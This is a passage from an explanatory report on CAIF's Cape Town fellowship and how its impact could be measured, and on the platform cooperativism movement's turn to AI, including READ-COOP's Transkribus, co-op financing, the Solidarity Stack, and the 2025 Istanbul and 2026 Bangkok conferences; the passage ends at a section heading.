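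The Cape Town fellowship was CAIF's most ambitious training partnership. AI Safety South Africa ran it from January to April 2026, while CAIF provided funding and oversaw the research. The fellowship offered fellows $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights, according to the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025).

More than 1,000 people applied for the fellowship, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers' crowdfunding appeal on Manifund. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows because they thought a smaller group would lose the benefits of a network, but at the time they had money for only six. Each place cost about $20,500. CAIF promised $100,000 if the organisers raised another $35,000, though they expected CAIF to drop that condition.

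Ten fellows eventually took part, which would have cost about $205,000 at that price. They came from eight countries, including South Africa and Sudan, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Their mentors included Conitzer, Leibo and Zhijing Jin.

Low and Duys built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can learn people's views and represent them faithfully in a discussion. Omer Abead developed a way to test whether agents share private information at the right times. Akash Kundu studied how agents that resemble one another might cooperate, a problem related to Conitzer's work on identical copies. More than 80 guests attended the closing event.

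The organisers have published the fellows' posters and an impact report. Leo Hyams, who directs AI Safety South Africa and ran the programme, said it had produced "phenomenal outcomes". His praise isn't independent evidence, and April 2026 is too recent to know whether the fellows will stay in the field. The posters at least show that a group of early-career researchers can produce presentable work in three months. The organisers also wanted to create more opportunities for AI safety researchers in Africa, and the number of fellows who find research jobs there will be a good test of that.

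### How could CAIF measure its effect?

CAIF's main evidence about its schools is a survey of attendees of the 2024 school. According to Tilli, 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. That is encouraging, but people often feel enthusiastic after an interesting week, and this may fade. They may also have wanted to please their hosts, who award grants and fellowships. CAIF had also selected them partly for their motivation, so the survey can't show whether the school attracted anyone who would otherwise have worked on something else.

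The figure could also understate the school's value, because someone already determined to work in the field would have to answer that their motivation hadn't increased, even if they met a future collaborator there.

CAIF's programmes keep some people involved for several years. Tewolde, Kundu and Chacon-Chamorro all took part in the Concordia Contest. Tewolde became a PhD fellow, Kundu went to Cape Town and Chacon-Chamorro attended the Marlow school. Formanek, one of the first PhD fellows, later helped to manage the Cape Town fellowship. But these examples include only people who kept returning, not those who attended once and lost interest.

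A fair test would compare people who attended with similar people who didn't. CAIF could do this because it has more good applicants than places. It could give places to the strongest applicants as usual and choose among the borderline ones by lottery. Two years later it would ask everyone in the lottery what they were working on.

Suppose a lottery gives places to 20 borderline applicants and turns away another 20. If 12 of those who attended and 8 of those who didn't now work on cooperative AI, the school accounts for only about 4 of the 12. In groups this small, that difference could easily be luck. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% reliably, CAIF would need nearly 100 people in each group, or about five years of such lotteries. It could learn something sooner by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted in past years with those it narrowly rejected, although the two groups would differ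 slightly in ability.

Other events need different tests. For the retreats, CAIF could ask participants to name the collaborations they started, then check a year later which had produced a paper or a grant application. For the Concordia Contest, it could rerun the 2024 agents with a current language model on new scenarios. If the same agents ranked highest, their designers would have found something useful about cooperation. A completely different ranking would suggest that the teams had mostly learned to work around the weaknesses of Gemma 2.

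## How did the cooperative movement come to work on AI?

The part of the cooperative movement that works on AI grew out of a debate about unpaid work on the internet. Scholz (2009), in *Introduction Trebor Scholz (The Internet as Playground and Factory)*, traced his interest in the subject to his short 2007 essay "What The MySpace Generation Should Know About Working For Free". Universities invited him to give talks, and in November 2009 he held a three-day conference on digital labour at The New School. Several hundred people came, according to *Conference Report* (Fuchs, 2009).

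### From unpaid labour to platform co-ops

Scholz wrote in his introduction to the event, on the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Conference 2009* page, that internet companies profit from what users post and from the data they leave behind. One of his examples was Google's Image Labeler, a game whose players described pictures for the company without pay. He doubted that wages were the answer, because the payment for labelling one image might be insultingly small. He wanted users to be able to take their data and leave, but he didn't yet propose that they own the sites.

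By 2014 Scholz had turned to companies such as Uber and TaskRabbit, which did pay their workers but which critics accused of treating them badly. He proposed a new remedy in an article republished as Grassroots Economic Organizing's *Platform Cooperativism vs. the Sharing Economy* (2015), asking readers to imagine copying such a company's core algorithm and running it under different ownership. The journalist Nathan Schneider made a similar case in his 2014 article "Owning is the New Sharing".

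Scholz called platform cooperativism a "remedy for the corrosive effects of capitalism", but he also said it didn't have to reject the market, as *Entrepreneurial activism* notes. A platform co-op therefore has to win customers from its commercial rivals, which is harder than copying their software. In ride-hailing, passengers prefer the app with the most drivers, and drivers prefer the one with the most passengers, so a newcomer has to spend heavily to attract both.

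Scholz and Schneider organised a conference on platform cooperativism in November 2015, and Resilience's *Trebor Scholz's New Report on Platform Cooperativism* (2016) describes the conference as a turning point. Two months after the conference, the New York office of the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, published Scholz's report on the subject.

The conferences were held every year from 2014 to 2025 except 2020. New York hosted them through 2019, except in 2018, when Hong Kong did. Later ones took place in Berlin (2021), Rio de Janeiro (2022), Thiruvananthapuram in India (2023), Mombasa (2024) and Istanbul (2025). The PCC calls the Istanbul meeting its eleventh, so it counts from 2014 and treats the 2009 conference as a forerunner.

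### From platforms to AI

In its review of 2025, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2025) wrote that it had moved its focus "decisively" from platform co-ops to AI over the previous two years. It said AI was important because other services depend on it as infrastructure, organisations use it to govern people, and it gives power to those who control it.

The first reason matters most for co-ops. Suppose translators own their platform and vote on its rules, but the platform runs on a language model rented from a large company. If the company doubles its price or withdraws the model, the translators have no vote. Owning the platform protects them from a bad platform owner, but they now depend on the model's supplier. The PCC therefore widened its work to include data, models and computing power.

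The cooperative movement turned to AI late. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the main books on platform co-ops, including one Scholz published in 2023, hardly dealt with developing AI. Scholz had written in 2016 that anyone designing for the future labour market would have to contend with AI, but the PCC turned to it only after ChatGPT had made it a public issue.

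The PCC describes the change as an expansion of its earlier work. It may also have wanted a new subject because platform co-ops had remained a very small part of the digital economy. AI is no easier a field for co-ops, since advanced AI costs far more to build than a delivery app.

### Who takes part and what do they want?

People in the PCC's network broadly agree that workers and communities should control more of the technology they depend on, but they need different things from AI.

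Technologists have formed worker co-ops, such as Hypha in Toronto, and some of these, including Animorph and Code-Operative, offer expertise in machine learning. Other co-ops seldom seem to hire them. According to Co-op News' *Co-op Congress*, Richard Rowley of the technology co-op Agile Collective cited a study of Britain's 50 largest co-ops and mutuals at a British co-op congress. The study found none with a website that a technology co-op had identifiably built or hosted.

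Data co-ops aim to control information about their members. Swiss researchers set up MIDATA in 2015 to let people manage their own health data, and PescaData works with small-scale fishing organisations in Latin America. An AI developer can collect data from thousands of individuals who have no power to negotiate. If those people pool their data in a co-op, the developer has to bargain with them as a group.

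Federations represent existing co-ops, many of them in farming, banking and housing. The International Cooperative Alliance, the worldwide federation, publishes the seven principles co-ops are meant to follow, including democratic control by members and cooperation with other co-ops. Cooperatives Europe is its European branch. Most of these co-ops probably have a more immediate interest in using AI well than in building it.

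Unions usually bargain with employers rather than replace them. Linda Huber, a fellow at the PCC's research institute, is developing the idea of an "AI Labor Council", in which workers would assess the risks of new technology at work and propose changes. She studies healthcare, and an ordinary hospital could set up such a council, so unions can get much of what they want from AI without turning employers into co-ops.

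Data workers, who label and check the material used to train AI, have the closest link to the 2009 conference, because many are paid to do the kind of labelling that Image Labeler's players did for free. They want better pay and conditions. Activists tend to have wider aims, such as reducing AI's environmental damage or giving people in poorer countries more say in how AI is governed.

The Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy (ICDE) is the research arm of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC). It gives scholars one-year fellowships that don't require them to move to New York. The PCC's *Welcome to the 2025/2026 Cohort of ICDE Research Fellows* lists ten people, whose subjects include co-op data centres, Brazilian community currencies and new ways to finance platform co-ops. None of the ten descriptions mentions training or testing an AI model. The fellows mostly study organisations,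 laws and money, whereas most CAIF fellows study how AI agents behave.

### Transkribus, an AI service that its users can own

Transkribus, a service owned by the co-op READ-COOP, is the movement's best-documented example of co-op AI. Users upload photographs of old documents, and the software finds the lines of writing and turns them into text. Users then correct the mistakes and can train a model on a particular person's handwriting. READ-COOP also uses people's transcriptions to improve the models it offers to everyone. In READ-COOP's own tests, the average model gets about one handwritten character in 20 wrong.

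The European Commission paid for the early development of Transkribus through two research projects, worth €2.4 million and €8.2 million. By early 2019 Transkribus had 20,000 registered users and was largely free, but the second grant was about to end. Günter Mühlberger of the University of Innsbruck, who led the second project, had suggested in his 2015 funding application that a co-op could take over. He argued that a co-op can trade like a business while trying to serve its members instead of maximising profit. He also liked that members can sell their shares only at face value, so nobody can speculate on them.

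READ-COOP began in July 2019 as a European Cooperative Society, a legal form for co-ops with members in more than one EU country. It needed at least €30,000 in capital, which came from the first members' shares and from contracts to transcribe large collections, including records in the Dutch and Finnish national archives.

Institutions can have more votes than individuals, but they pay more for each one:

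| | Individual | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| **Price of the first vote** | €250 (one share) | €1,000 (four shares) |
| **Maximum votes** | 1 | 5 (for 20 shares, or €5,000) |
| **Annual fee** | €62.50 | €250 |

A national archive can therefore outvote a local historian by five to one. This departs from the usual rule of one member, one vote, but the limit still stops anyone from buying control.

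Members vote on changes to the co-op's rules and oversee its finances, and at least two employees sit on the board. Members also get discounts, monthly meetings and direct access to the developers. Ordinary users can buy transcriptions but have no vote unless they join. In October 2025 READ-COOP had 261 members and more than 400,000 registered users, or about one member for every 1,500 accounts, according to *Cooperative AI in the Archive* (Terras, 2025). Most of the people who rely on Transkribus don't govern it, though the ratio exaggerates the gap because a university may join on behalf of hundreds of users and only about 5,000 people use the service each day.

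READ-COOP's members have also become less likely to take part in its governance. In 2020, 62% attended the annual meeting or sent a proxy, compared with 29% in 2025, although the number rose from 34 to 75 as the membership grew. Turnout is still unusually high for a co-op, since Terras and colleagues cite research in which at least 95% of co-op members took no part in governance.

Melissa Terras, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who has served on READ-COOP's board, says the co-op can't sell itself to another company or become a conventional business, because every co-owner would have to agree. She says it also can't raise money from venture capitalists, who invest in young companies hoping to sell their shares for much more. If an investment firm bought 1,000 shares for €250,000 and the business then tripled in value, the firm would still have only five votes and its shares would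 still be worth €250,000.

Terras and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 when it needed investment. READ-COOP's managers can't make such a change alone, so its members don't have to trust them to resist it. But the same rule leaves the co-op vulnerable if it runs short of cash, because it could ask its members to buy more shares but couldn't seek rescue from a buyer. This is a serious risk because the co-op could lose customers to general-purpose language models that recognise handwriting.

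Thibault Clérice, who reviewed the paper for the journal, refused to approve its first version. Neither side was neutral, since he works on a competing tool and seven of the paper's nine authors sat on READ-COOP's board. He thought the paper gave the co-op structure too much credit. Transkribus had two advantages that an ordinary company could also have benefited from. It was the first service of its kind that people could use without running the software themselves, and its users can't take their trained models elsewhere. If one university in a joint project uses Transkribus, its partners may have to use it too.

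Clérice also compared READ-COOP with OpenAI, because both improve their models with material from users, sell the results and keep the models closed. The authors replied that users can export their documents and transcripts, that members can vote on how the co-op uses its technology, and that larger AI companies could exploit the models if READ-COOP published them. READ-COOP is no more open than many commercial AI companies, but its owners can't sell it for a profit. The revised paper acknowledges the advantages that Clérice described. The paper is good evidence that a co-op can run a useful AI service for several years, but much weaker evidence that Transkribus succeeded because it was a co-op.

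Terras and her co-authors searched for a year and found no co-op, apart from the one behind Transkribus, that openly developed and hosted its own AI platform for others to use. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) also studies Transkribus to examine how co-ops can govern AI.

### Can co-ops raise the money?

The main objection to co-op AI is that it needs more money than co-ops can raise, which Scholz and Tortorici partly concede. The rules that protect members from investors also discourage investment. Even if all 261 of READ-COOP's members held 20 shares, the number that gives an institution its maximum vote, they would have contributed only €1.3 million, about an eighth of what the European Commission paid to develop Transkribus. OpenAI raised $17.9 billion between 2015 and 2024, more than a thousand times what the Commission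 spent.

Data co-ops have a similar problem. Their members can easily contribute data, but training a model on it takes computing power that they probably don't own. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a data co-op lasts only if a partner supplies the computing power.

The record of platform co-ops partly supports the objection. The idea has spread widely, with an online directory listing 638 co-op projects in 53 countries in October 2024. But Schneider himself wrote in 2021 that their market share was "close to negligible", and Scholz has called the lack of start-up finance a major obstacle. Co-ops were short of capital before platform cooperativism too. The British internet co-op Poptel ran out of it in 2002.

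On the other hand, Terras and colleagues cite figures in which about 80% of co-ops survived their first five years, compared with 44% of companies in general. Those figures cover all co-ops, not just platforms. They may also overstate the advantage of being a co-op, because people who manage to start one despite the shortage of finance could be unusually determined or have unusually loyal customers. Co-ops may well last once they exist, but that doesn't help them grow large enough to compete with Uber or OpenAI.

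A co-op with a narrow task and loyal users may be able to pay for AI by adapting an existing model. READ-COOP, which serves archives and historians, adapted a text-recognition model called TrOCR. In October 2024 it had 36 employees, many of them part-time. This approach doesn't help the translators who rent a general-purpose language model, because a co-op would need far more money to replace that model.

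A second answer is public money. Terras told the co-op congress that others could copy Transkribus if they also had about €10 million for development, a committed community, a large market and volunteer labour. She and her colleagues want research funders to encourage co-ops when publicly funded projects become businesses. This makes sense because a co-op would stop private investors from cheaply buying technology that taxpayers paid for and keeping the profits. But few co-ops can expect €10 million. Scholz, who also reviewed the paper and approved the revised version, called READ-COOP "wonderful" but "an aberration" that can't serve as a blueprint for the wider movement.

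Public support also doesn't guarantee customers. Two of the ICDE's fellows are studying government-led platforms that failed against commercial rivals: Savaari, a ride-hailing app in the Indian state of Kerala, and BaedalTeukgeup, a delivery app in South Korea. Since neither was a co-op, these cases don't show how a co-op would have fared with the same help.

Others in the movement want to use the money that co-ops already have. Rowley told the congress that governments couldn't always provide investment but that "there is money in the co-op sector". He suggested, for example, that retail co-ops could pay for shared technology. Scholz also sees potential in very large co-ops, especially banks, some of which earn billions a year. But he warns that many of them are co-ops in name only, and a bank that behaves like its commercial competitors may see no reason to finance an alternative to large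 technology companies.

Co-ops could also reduce the cost by sharing equipment. In Tameside, near Manchester, public bodies and private companies have combined parts of their fibre networks in a co-op that also runs a data centre. Each member has one vote, so the largest can't take over. Tara Merk, another ICDE fellow, is studying whether co-op data centres could support AI in a similar way. Scholz's proposed Solidarity Stack would extend this approach to everything an AI service needs by linking community-owned energy, data centres, models and platforms. Sharing makes better use of equipment that members already have or can afford, but someone still has to pay for the expensive chips that run AI.

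Co-ops could also attract investors without giving them votes. At the ICDE, Dorleta Urrutia-Onate of Mondragon University is studying two ways to do this. One is securitisation, in which a co-op would sell investors a claim on some of its future income. The other is an impact bond, whose investors get their money back, usually from a public body, if a project achieves an agreed social result. Either could bring in more than the members can contribute. But securitisation works only for a co-op with a fairly predictable income, and an impact bond needs a result that someone can measure and is willing to pay for.

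Investors without votes can still influence a co-op, because it may avoid decisions they dislike if it will need their money again. The ICDE has planned a talk on this problem for 5 November 2026. According to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's announcement, *Nov 5* (2026), the speaker argues that community-owned AI can stay democratic only if changes to its finance, governance and infrastructure protect it from corporate control.

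## What happened at the Cooperative AI conference in Istanbul, and what followed?

The Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC) held its Cooperative AI conference in Istanbul from 11 to 14 November 2025. Scholz and Tortorici convened it, and the host was NeedsMap, a Turkish platform that matches people in a crisis with services that can help. In the PCC's *Save the Date*, the organisers called it the first global conference on co-ops and AI.

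Participants came from about 30 countries. Scholz said "nearly 30" in his keynote (the text is the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Solidarity Stack*), and the consortium's *Voices from Istanbul* gives more than 30. Neither text gives the total number of participants.

The New School also ran a 15-week online course, "AI Without Bosses", from late August to mid-December 2025. Nearly 200 people from 33 countries took part. The course moved from criticism of AI to alternatives and then to action. The organisers planned for students to meet some people involved in the conference.

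The conference began with *In the Belly of AI*, a documentary about the badly paid people who label data and moderate content for AI companies. The rest of the programme included workshops, panels and a session where participants read poems to one another.

### Why do the organisers care about ownership?

A few weeks before the conference, Scholz and Tortorici published the essay "Cooperative AI?" to frame the discussion. They argue that most proposals for fairer AI avoid the question of who owns it. For example, a delivery company that publishes its pay algorithm and invites its riders to comment can still ignore them and cut their pay.

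Scholz and Tortorici think co-ops could do better because they have practised democratic ownership for nearly two centuries. But much of their essay describes how co-ops have failed. The Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg argued that a worker co-op competing with ordinary companies has to discipline its members as harshly as a capitalist employer would. Scholz and Tortorici give modern examples that partly support her. Several large co-op banks now trade on stock exchanges, and some co-ops manage Amazon's delivery drivers on exploitative terms.

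Scholz and Tortorici conclude that co-ops need political allies, including unions and social movements. They think the most plausible way to build Cooperative AI is hybrid ownership, in which co-ops, public institutions and grassroots groups share control. Public money would ease the shortage of capital, but governments that provide it may also want control, so they suggest offering city governments stakes that don't carry it. They have good reason to be careful, since they also describe how state-run co-ops in many African countries became tools of government instead of serving their members.

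The essay is clearer about alliances than about what an individual co-op should do. Scholz and Tortorici (2025), in *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI*, a *Harvard Business Review* article from June, had already proposed five tasks:

- Give people democratic control over their data, as MIDATA and PescaData do.
- Connect researchers with civil society and policymakers.
- Teach people about AI, including who gains power from it.
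- Build other forms of ownership, such as shared data and co-op cloud services.
- Adapt AI to the seven co-op principles.

A co-op with little money could start on the second and third tasks straight away. The fourth would do most to change who owns AI, but it is the most expensive.

### Designing a community data centre

One workshop in Istanbul dealt directly with that fourth task. Morshed Mannan, who teaches law and technology at the University of Edinburgh, and Tara Merk asked groups of participants to design a data centre that a community could own. According to Scholz's account for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, every group independently chose a distributed design, in which small computers in homes or apartment buildings share storage and processing. Some participants wanted to run these computers on solar power, while others imagined multi-storey co-op data centres with plants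 on the roof.

Scholz warned in the keynote about a fire at a South Korean data centre that destroyed 800 terabytes of public records. An essay on Thailand's options, Prachatai's *เอไอสมานฉันท์ (Solidarity AI) กับทางเลือกของประเทศไทย* (2026), opens with the same fire, which also destroyed nearly a hundred government systems and interrupted hundreds more. The fire is a strong argument for a distributed network, which can survive the loss of one building, but a weaker one for co-op ownership, because a company or government can also keep copies in several places.

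A network of home computers would be poorly suited to training a large model because the computers would have to exchange updates repeatedly. A fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up about 16 gigabytes. Sending one full update would take 21 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, and about a third of a second over a fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second. Engineers can compress the updates or send them less often, but the gap is very large.

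Home computers are better suited to storing files or running a small, already trained model. Another project presented in Istanbul shows how a co-op might use such a model. Austin Robey's *Reflections from the Platform Cooperativism Conference in Istanbul* describes Roo, an AI tool that the Toronto co-op Hypha hosts itself. Roo helps Hypha's workers find information about their co-op without giving that information to OpenAI or Google.

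Participants also debated who counts as the community. Suppose a data centre occupies the basement of a building with 50 residents and serves 500 people elsewhere. If everyone has one vote, the users can outvote the residents by ten to one on how much noise and heat the machines may produce. The co-op could let the residents veto such decisions, but it would then have to define what the veto covers.

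### The Solidarity Stack

Scholz presented the Solidarity Stack, an idea he developed with Mannan, in his keynote. Engineers use "stack" for a set of technologies in which each layer depends on the ones below it. Scholz argued that a few companies control every layer of today's AI, and that communities should build or take over an alternative at each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Scholz's examples |
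|---|---|---|
| **Earth** | Minerals and energy | Co-op mines and shared renewable energy in Colombia, Chile, South Africa and Austria |
| **Digital infrastructure** | Servers and data centres | Hostsharing in Germany and the co-op data centre in Ashton, near Manchester |
| **Data** | Personal information | A teacher in Zurich who decides who may use her health, location and spending records |
| **Algorithmic development** | Writing software | Facttic in Argentina, Outlandish in London and the Patio network |
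| **Labour** | Coding, labelling data and moderating content | New co-ops formed by data workers |
| **Application** | AI tools that businesses use | Sicredi, a Brazilian financial co-op, and Arla, a Danish dairy co-op |
| **Model and user** | Training AI and deciding how to use it | The African Tech Worker Cooperative, which content moderators helped to found |
| **Governance** | Rules for the whole system | SWIFT, the payment-messaging network that banks own together, and Project Cybersyn in Chile |

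Some of these examples are much stronger than others. Hostsharing and the Ashton data centre already provide the service their layer needs. The Zurich teacher controls her own data, but individual control isn't the same as collective ownership. Sicredi's AI tools free staff to spend more time with members, and Arla uses forecasts to reduce waste. Scholz himself asked whether tools like these make co-ops more dependent on large AI companies.

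The governance examples are the furthest from AI. Project Cybersyn was the Chilean government's attempt in the 1970s to manage the country's economy through a computer network. SWIFT is a better precedent because it is a co-op that works across borders, but its members are banks that all need to exchange payment messages, while miners, data workers and software users have less in common.

The stack also lacks a layer for making chips. Scholz said that Nvidia designs nearly all specialised AI chips and that even a publicly backed European stack would depend on them. A community that owned something at every layer in the table could therefore still have to buy chips from Nvidia.

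Scholz conceded that the stack was not an alternative to industrial-scale language models and that co-ops would be working in the "cracks" of the existing system. In an interview for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, he said the aim was "not to take down OpenAI" but to build feasible alternatives. This is realistic, but it weakens his claim that connecting existing projects would let co-ops escape exploitative supply chains, because a co-op that rents a large company's model is still part of those chains.

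### Why is it hard to connect the pieces?

Scholz said that people who develop such alternatives often face a collective action problem rather than a technical one. Suppose, for example, that ten co-ops each pay £80,000 a year for commercial cloud services, and a shared data centre would cost £600,000 a year to run. If all ten joined, each would pay £60,000 and save £20,000. If only five joined, each would pay £120,000, so no co-op would want to sign up before the others.

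The co-ops could solve this with a conditional commitment, as American states have done with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each would promise to join once at least eight had made the same promise. Eight members would pay £75,000 each, which is less than the commercial price, while seven would pay almost £86,000 each. Cooperative AI research studies this kind of problem, although the parties here are organisations and not AI agents.

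Scholz made a more informal proposal, asking participants to form "Solidarity Stack Circles", groups of three or four people who would start a small project, such as a language model for a particular culture. An online course in 2026 was to connect the circles, and he hoped they would eventually form a democratic organisation that could lead the work. Small groups are easy to start and little is lost if one fails, but they are less useful for financing a data centre, where established co-ops would have to commit money. The PCC's web page for its 2026 conference doesn't mention the circles.

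Robey found the full vision "bordering on impossible" but thought the stack was a useful map of where co-ops could intervene. That seems fair. The table helps a co-op find possible suppliers and partners, but it doesn't show that they could provide what the co-op needs at a price it can afford.

### What did people disagree about?

The sharpest disagreement was about co-ops themselves. Tortorici said that they "lack a democratic political voice", that the International Cooperative Alliance (ICA) fails to represent them politically, and that many of them exploit workers. In his essay with Scholz, he also criticised the alliance for working with companies such as IBM and Google.

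Giuseppe Guerini, who heads the alliance's European branch, was more favourable. He said that co-ops use AI for much the same tasks as other businesses but share the benefits differently, by reinvesting profits and improving work and services. But according to Co-operative News' *AI will change the world. Can co-ops give control to the people?*, he also warned that co-ops' data was fragmented and their training in AI was neither systematic nor continuous.

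Guerini was mainly describing what distinguishes a co-op when it works well, while Tortorici objected that many don't work that way. A survey of co-ops that have adopted AI could show who is closer to the truth, but it would need to cover whether members voted on the decision and whether the savings went to wages, lower prices or reserves. Mondragon plans a narrower study of how earlier waves of technology affected 30 of its co-ops.

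Tortorici also wants co-ops to take radical positions on wars, the environment and oppression. Federations have a practical reason to hesitate, because their members range from farmers to banks and have very different politics. Scholz and Tortorici call this variety one of the movement's strengths. They reply that co-ops adopted political neutrality in the 19th century to unite workers with different beliefs, and that it now mostly protects those who already have power. Both points have some merit, but a federation that took a position on every crisis would probably lose members whose money a co-op AI project would need.

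Another dispute was about whether AI's harms come from the technology or from the businesses that control it. Melissa Terras said that AI was "just lines of code" and that its harms came from business models. She argued that a co-op's members wouldn't allow exploitative uses of data. The Turkish writer Kaya Genç called the technology "inherently exploitative". He pointed to translators whom companies had hired to train the AI that would replace them.

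Terras can cite Transkribus as a useful AI service with an unusually democratic owner. But co-op members don't always object when other people are exploited, as the co-ops that manage Amazon's drivers show. A well-run co-op can also rent a model that badly paid data workers helped to train. The Solidarity Stack has a labour layer for this reason, and it is a more convincing response to Genç than co-op ownership of the finished service alone.

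Co-ops also have to decide what to do before alternatives exist. Amy Gittins of Co-operatives UK, a British federation, said the federation was encouraging staff to explore AI and training them to use it, although it had debated whether to use AI at all. Her colleague Ludovica Rogers, speaking for herself, compared relying on large technology companies' AI to an addiction to fossil fuels. Co-ops may fall behind their competitors if they wait, but building their work around a company's tools may make it expensive to leave.

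Robey, who is building the music platform Subvert, complained that researchers at the conference far outnumbered people who had started or run a co-op. This is one participant's impression, but both convenors were academics and many of the named speakers held university posts. Robey suggested that people who run co-ops should organise their own meetings.

### Did Silicon Valley co-opt the name?

On its conference page, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium accused private equity and Silicon Valley leaders of having "co-opted the language" of worker ownership and cooperative AI, but it didn't name any company or person. It urged co-ops to take the language back.

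If the charge is aimed at the research field, the dates don't support it, because Dafoe and colleagues named the field about three years before the PCC moved its focus to AI. The PCC gives no example of anyone in the cooperative movement using the phrase before then, so there is no evidence that the researchers took it from the movement.

"Silicon Valley" is also an odd description of the field's founders. The lead author was at Oxford, and CAIF is a British charity whose first funding came from Switzerland. But Google owned the laboratory where the other authors worked, so the accusation of corporate influence has some basis.

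The organisers may have meant something broader. In Istanbul, Terras complained that large technology companies were debasing the language of co-ops. The co-op movement has a much older claim to "cooperative" as the name of a member-owned enterprise, since British co-ops trace their modern history to 1844. A company that called its product cooperative to suggest that users controlled it would be misleading them. The research field, by contrast, uses the word in its ordinary sense of working together. People cooperated long before anyone founded a co-op, so neither community can reasonably claim the word for itself.

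Because of the shared name, someone looking for work on democratic ownership of AI may still find a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, and a researcher looking for work on negotiating agents may find a plan for co-op mines.

The phrase "collective intelligence" may cause similar confusion. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard quoted a Stanford Social Innovation Review article that presents the Solidarity Stack as "collective intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, in recognition of the human work behind AI. *Collective cooperative intelligence*, by Barfuss and colleagues, is about a different subject.

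### Have the two communities met?

There is little sign of contact between the conference and the Cooperative AI research field. Scholz and Tortorici's "Cooperative AI?" lists 32 references, none of them to the research field. Scholz and Co-operative News name none of CAIF's current trustees as speakers in their accounts of Istanbul. Robey writes that when someone in the audience asked whether any designers of the dominant AI systems were present, there were none. He doubted that they knew about the conference.

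The two communities also have different priorities. The funders of the $10 million call in June 2026 excluded projects that mainly address the concentration of power, which is the cooperative movement's central concern about AI.

One possible personal link is Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who is named in *Participants*, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's advance list for the 2026 conference. Tan studies how AI systems can infer people's goals to help them, which is close to the research field's work. Tan's listing shows only that the two communities may have an acquaintance in common.

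AI for democratic deliberation is the subject most likely to connect them. CAIF held a retreat on it in 2025, and its trustee Audrey Tang has practical experience in the area. Co-ops need better ways to involve their members, most of whom take no part in governance. Guerini said in Istanbul that co-ops should use AI to strengthen participation, and Dorleta Urrutia-Onate of Mondragon said that AI might be the first technology to challenge how co-ops make decisions.

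A co-op would be a good place to test tools such as Habermolt, the project from CAIF's Cape Town fellowship in which AI agents try to represent people's views. Suppose 200 members vote on a proposal and their agents separately predict how each will vote. The members approve it by 110 to 90. If the agents predict 170 votes (85%) correctly but mistake 30 yes votes for no votes, they will predict that the proposal fails by 120 to 80. Researchers would learn that they have to check for bias as well as accuracy, and the errors wouldn't harm the co-op because only the members' own votes would count.

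Researchers would get to study real decisions that matter to people but rarely endanger anyone, which fits the CAIF retreat's advice to start with low stakes. Co-ops might increase participation without paying to develop the software. They would probably want to know who owned the tool and the record of members' opinions. The researchers would need to settle that before the trial, because a company that held the record could learn how members were likely to vote.

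### From Istanbul to Bangkok

The PCC scheduled its next conference, "Solidarity AI", for 12–15 November 2026 at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. In *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (Co-operative News, 2026), published three days before the opening, Scholz expected more than 160 participants from over 170 organisations and 40 countries. There can be more organisations than participants because some people belong to several.

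The PCC didn't mention the research field when it explained the new name. In Co-operative News' *Platform co-op movement to hold Solidarity AI conference in Bangkok*, it said that "Solidarity AI" described a choice between AI governed by distant powers and AI shaped by the communities that live with it. The change is still surprising, since a year earlier the PCC had urged co-ops to reclaim the language of "cooperative AI".

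"Solidarity" does suit a wider range of projects. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium gives several examples that are not co-ops. One is Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland's government and public universities, trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Another is SEA-LION, a public research project in Singapore that develops AI for South-East Asian languages.

Public projects like these help with the movement's shortage of money. A co-op of translators could run its own copy of an open model without worrying that a supplier might withdraw it. The PCC's claim that such projects also keep their users in charge is doubtful. Anyone can adapt an open model, but the translators have no vote on what the Swiss government or universities do next.

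State ownership can be even further from democratic control. The PCC also lists Vietnam's national AI stack as a promising example, although Vietnam is a one-party state. In Istanbul, Genç had warned that Turkey's "national AI" reinforced the exclusion of women, Kurds and refugees, among others. The organisers therefore need a way to distinguish public AI that citizens control from AI that a government merely owns.

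Some other projects are closer to the original idea. In rural India, 500 people who manage land are turning CoRE Stack, a platform for coping with climate change, into a co-op they will run. Members of Origins Co-op, a network of Thai rubber farmers, own and govern the data from their farms.

The demands on the conference page also include legally binding rights to refuse AI, with oversight independent of the agency using it. A right to refuse could protect people who can't afford to build their own systems. For example, delivery riders might block an automated system for dismissing them without owning the platform or the model. The law would still have to specify whether each rider could refuse individually or a majority would decide for everyone.

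The organisers of the Bangkok conference found partners among established co-op bodies, including the ICA's Asia-Pacific branch, even though Tortorici had criticised the ICA in Istanbul and Scholz had said that global co-op associations were not suited to building the stack. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, also gave support, and a network of Asian universities offered to pay for ten participants.

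The advance list also includes four people from Thailand's National Innovation Agency, whose presence could be useful. Akkanut Wantanasombut, a Thai researcher, had said in Istanbul that his country's technology co-ops needed government support because they couldn't easily raise capital from workers.

Participants were due to write a set of "Bangkok Theses" and a shared glossary, which would be easier to assess than the general enthusiasm that followed Istanbul. A useful glossary would define "community" and "ownership" precisely enough to settle whether Apertus belongs in the same category as Transkribus. Scholz and the PCC were describing plans, so their accounts don't show what participants agreed on.

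### A training programme in Italy

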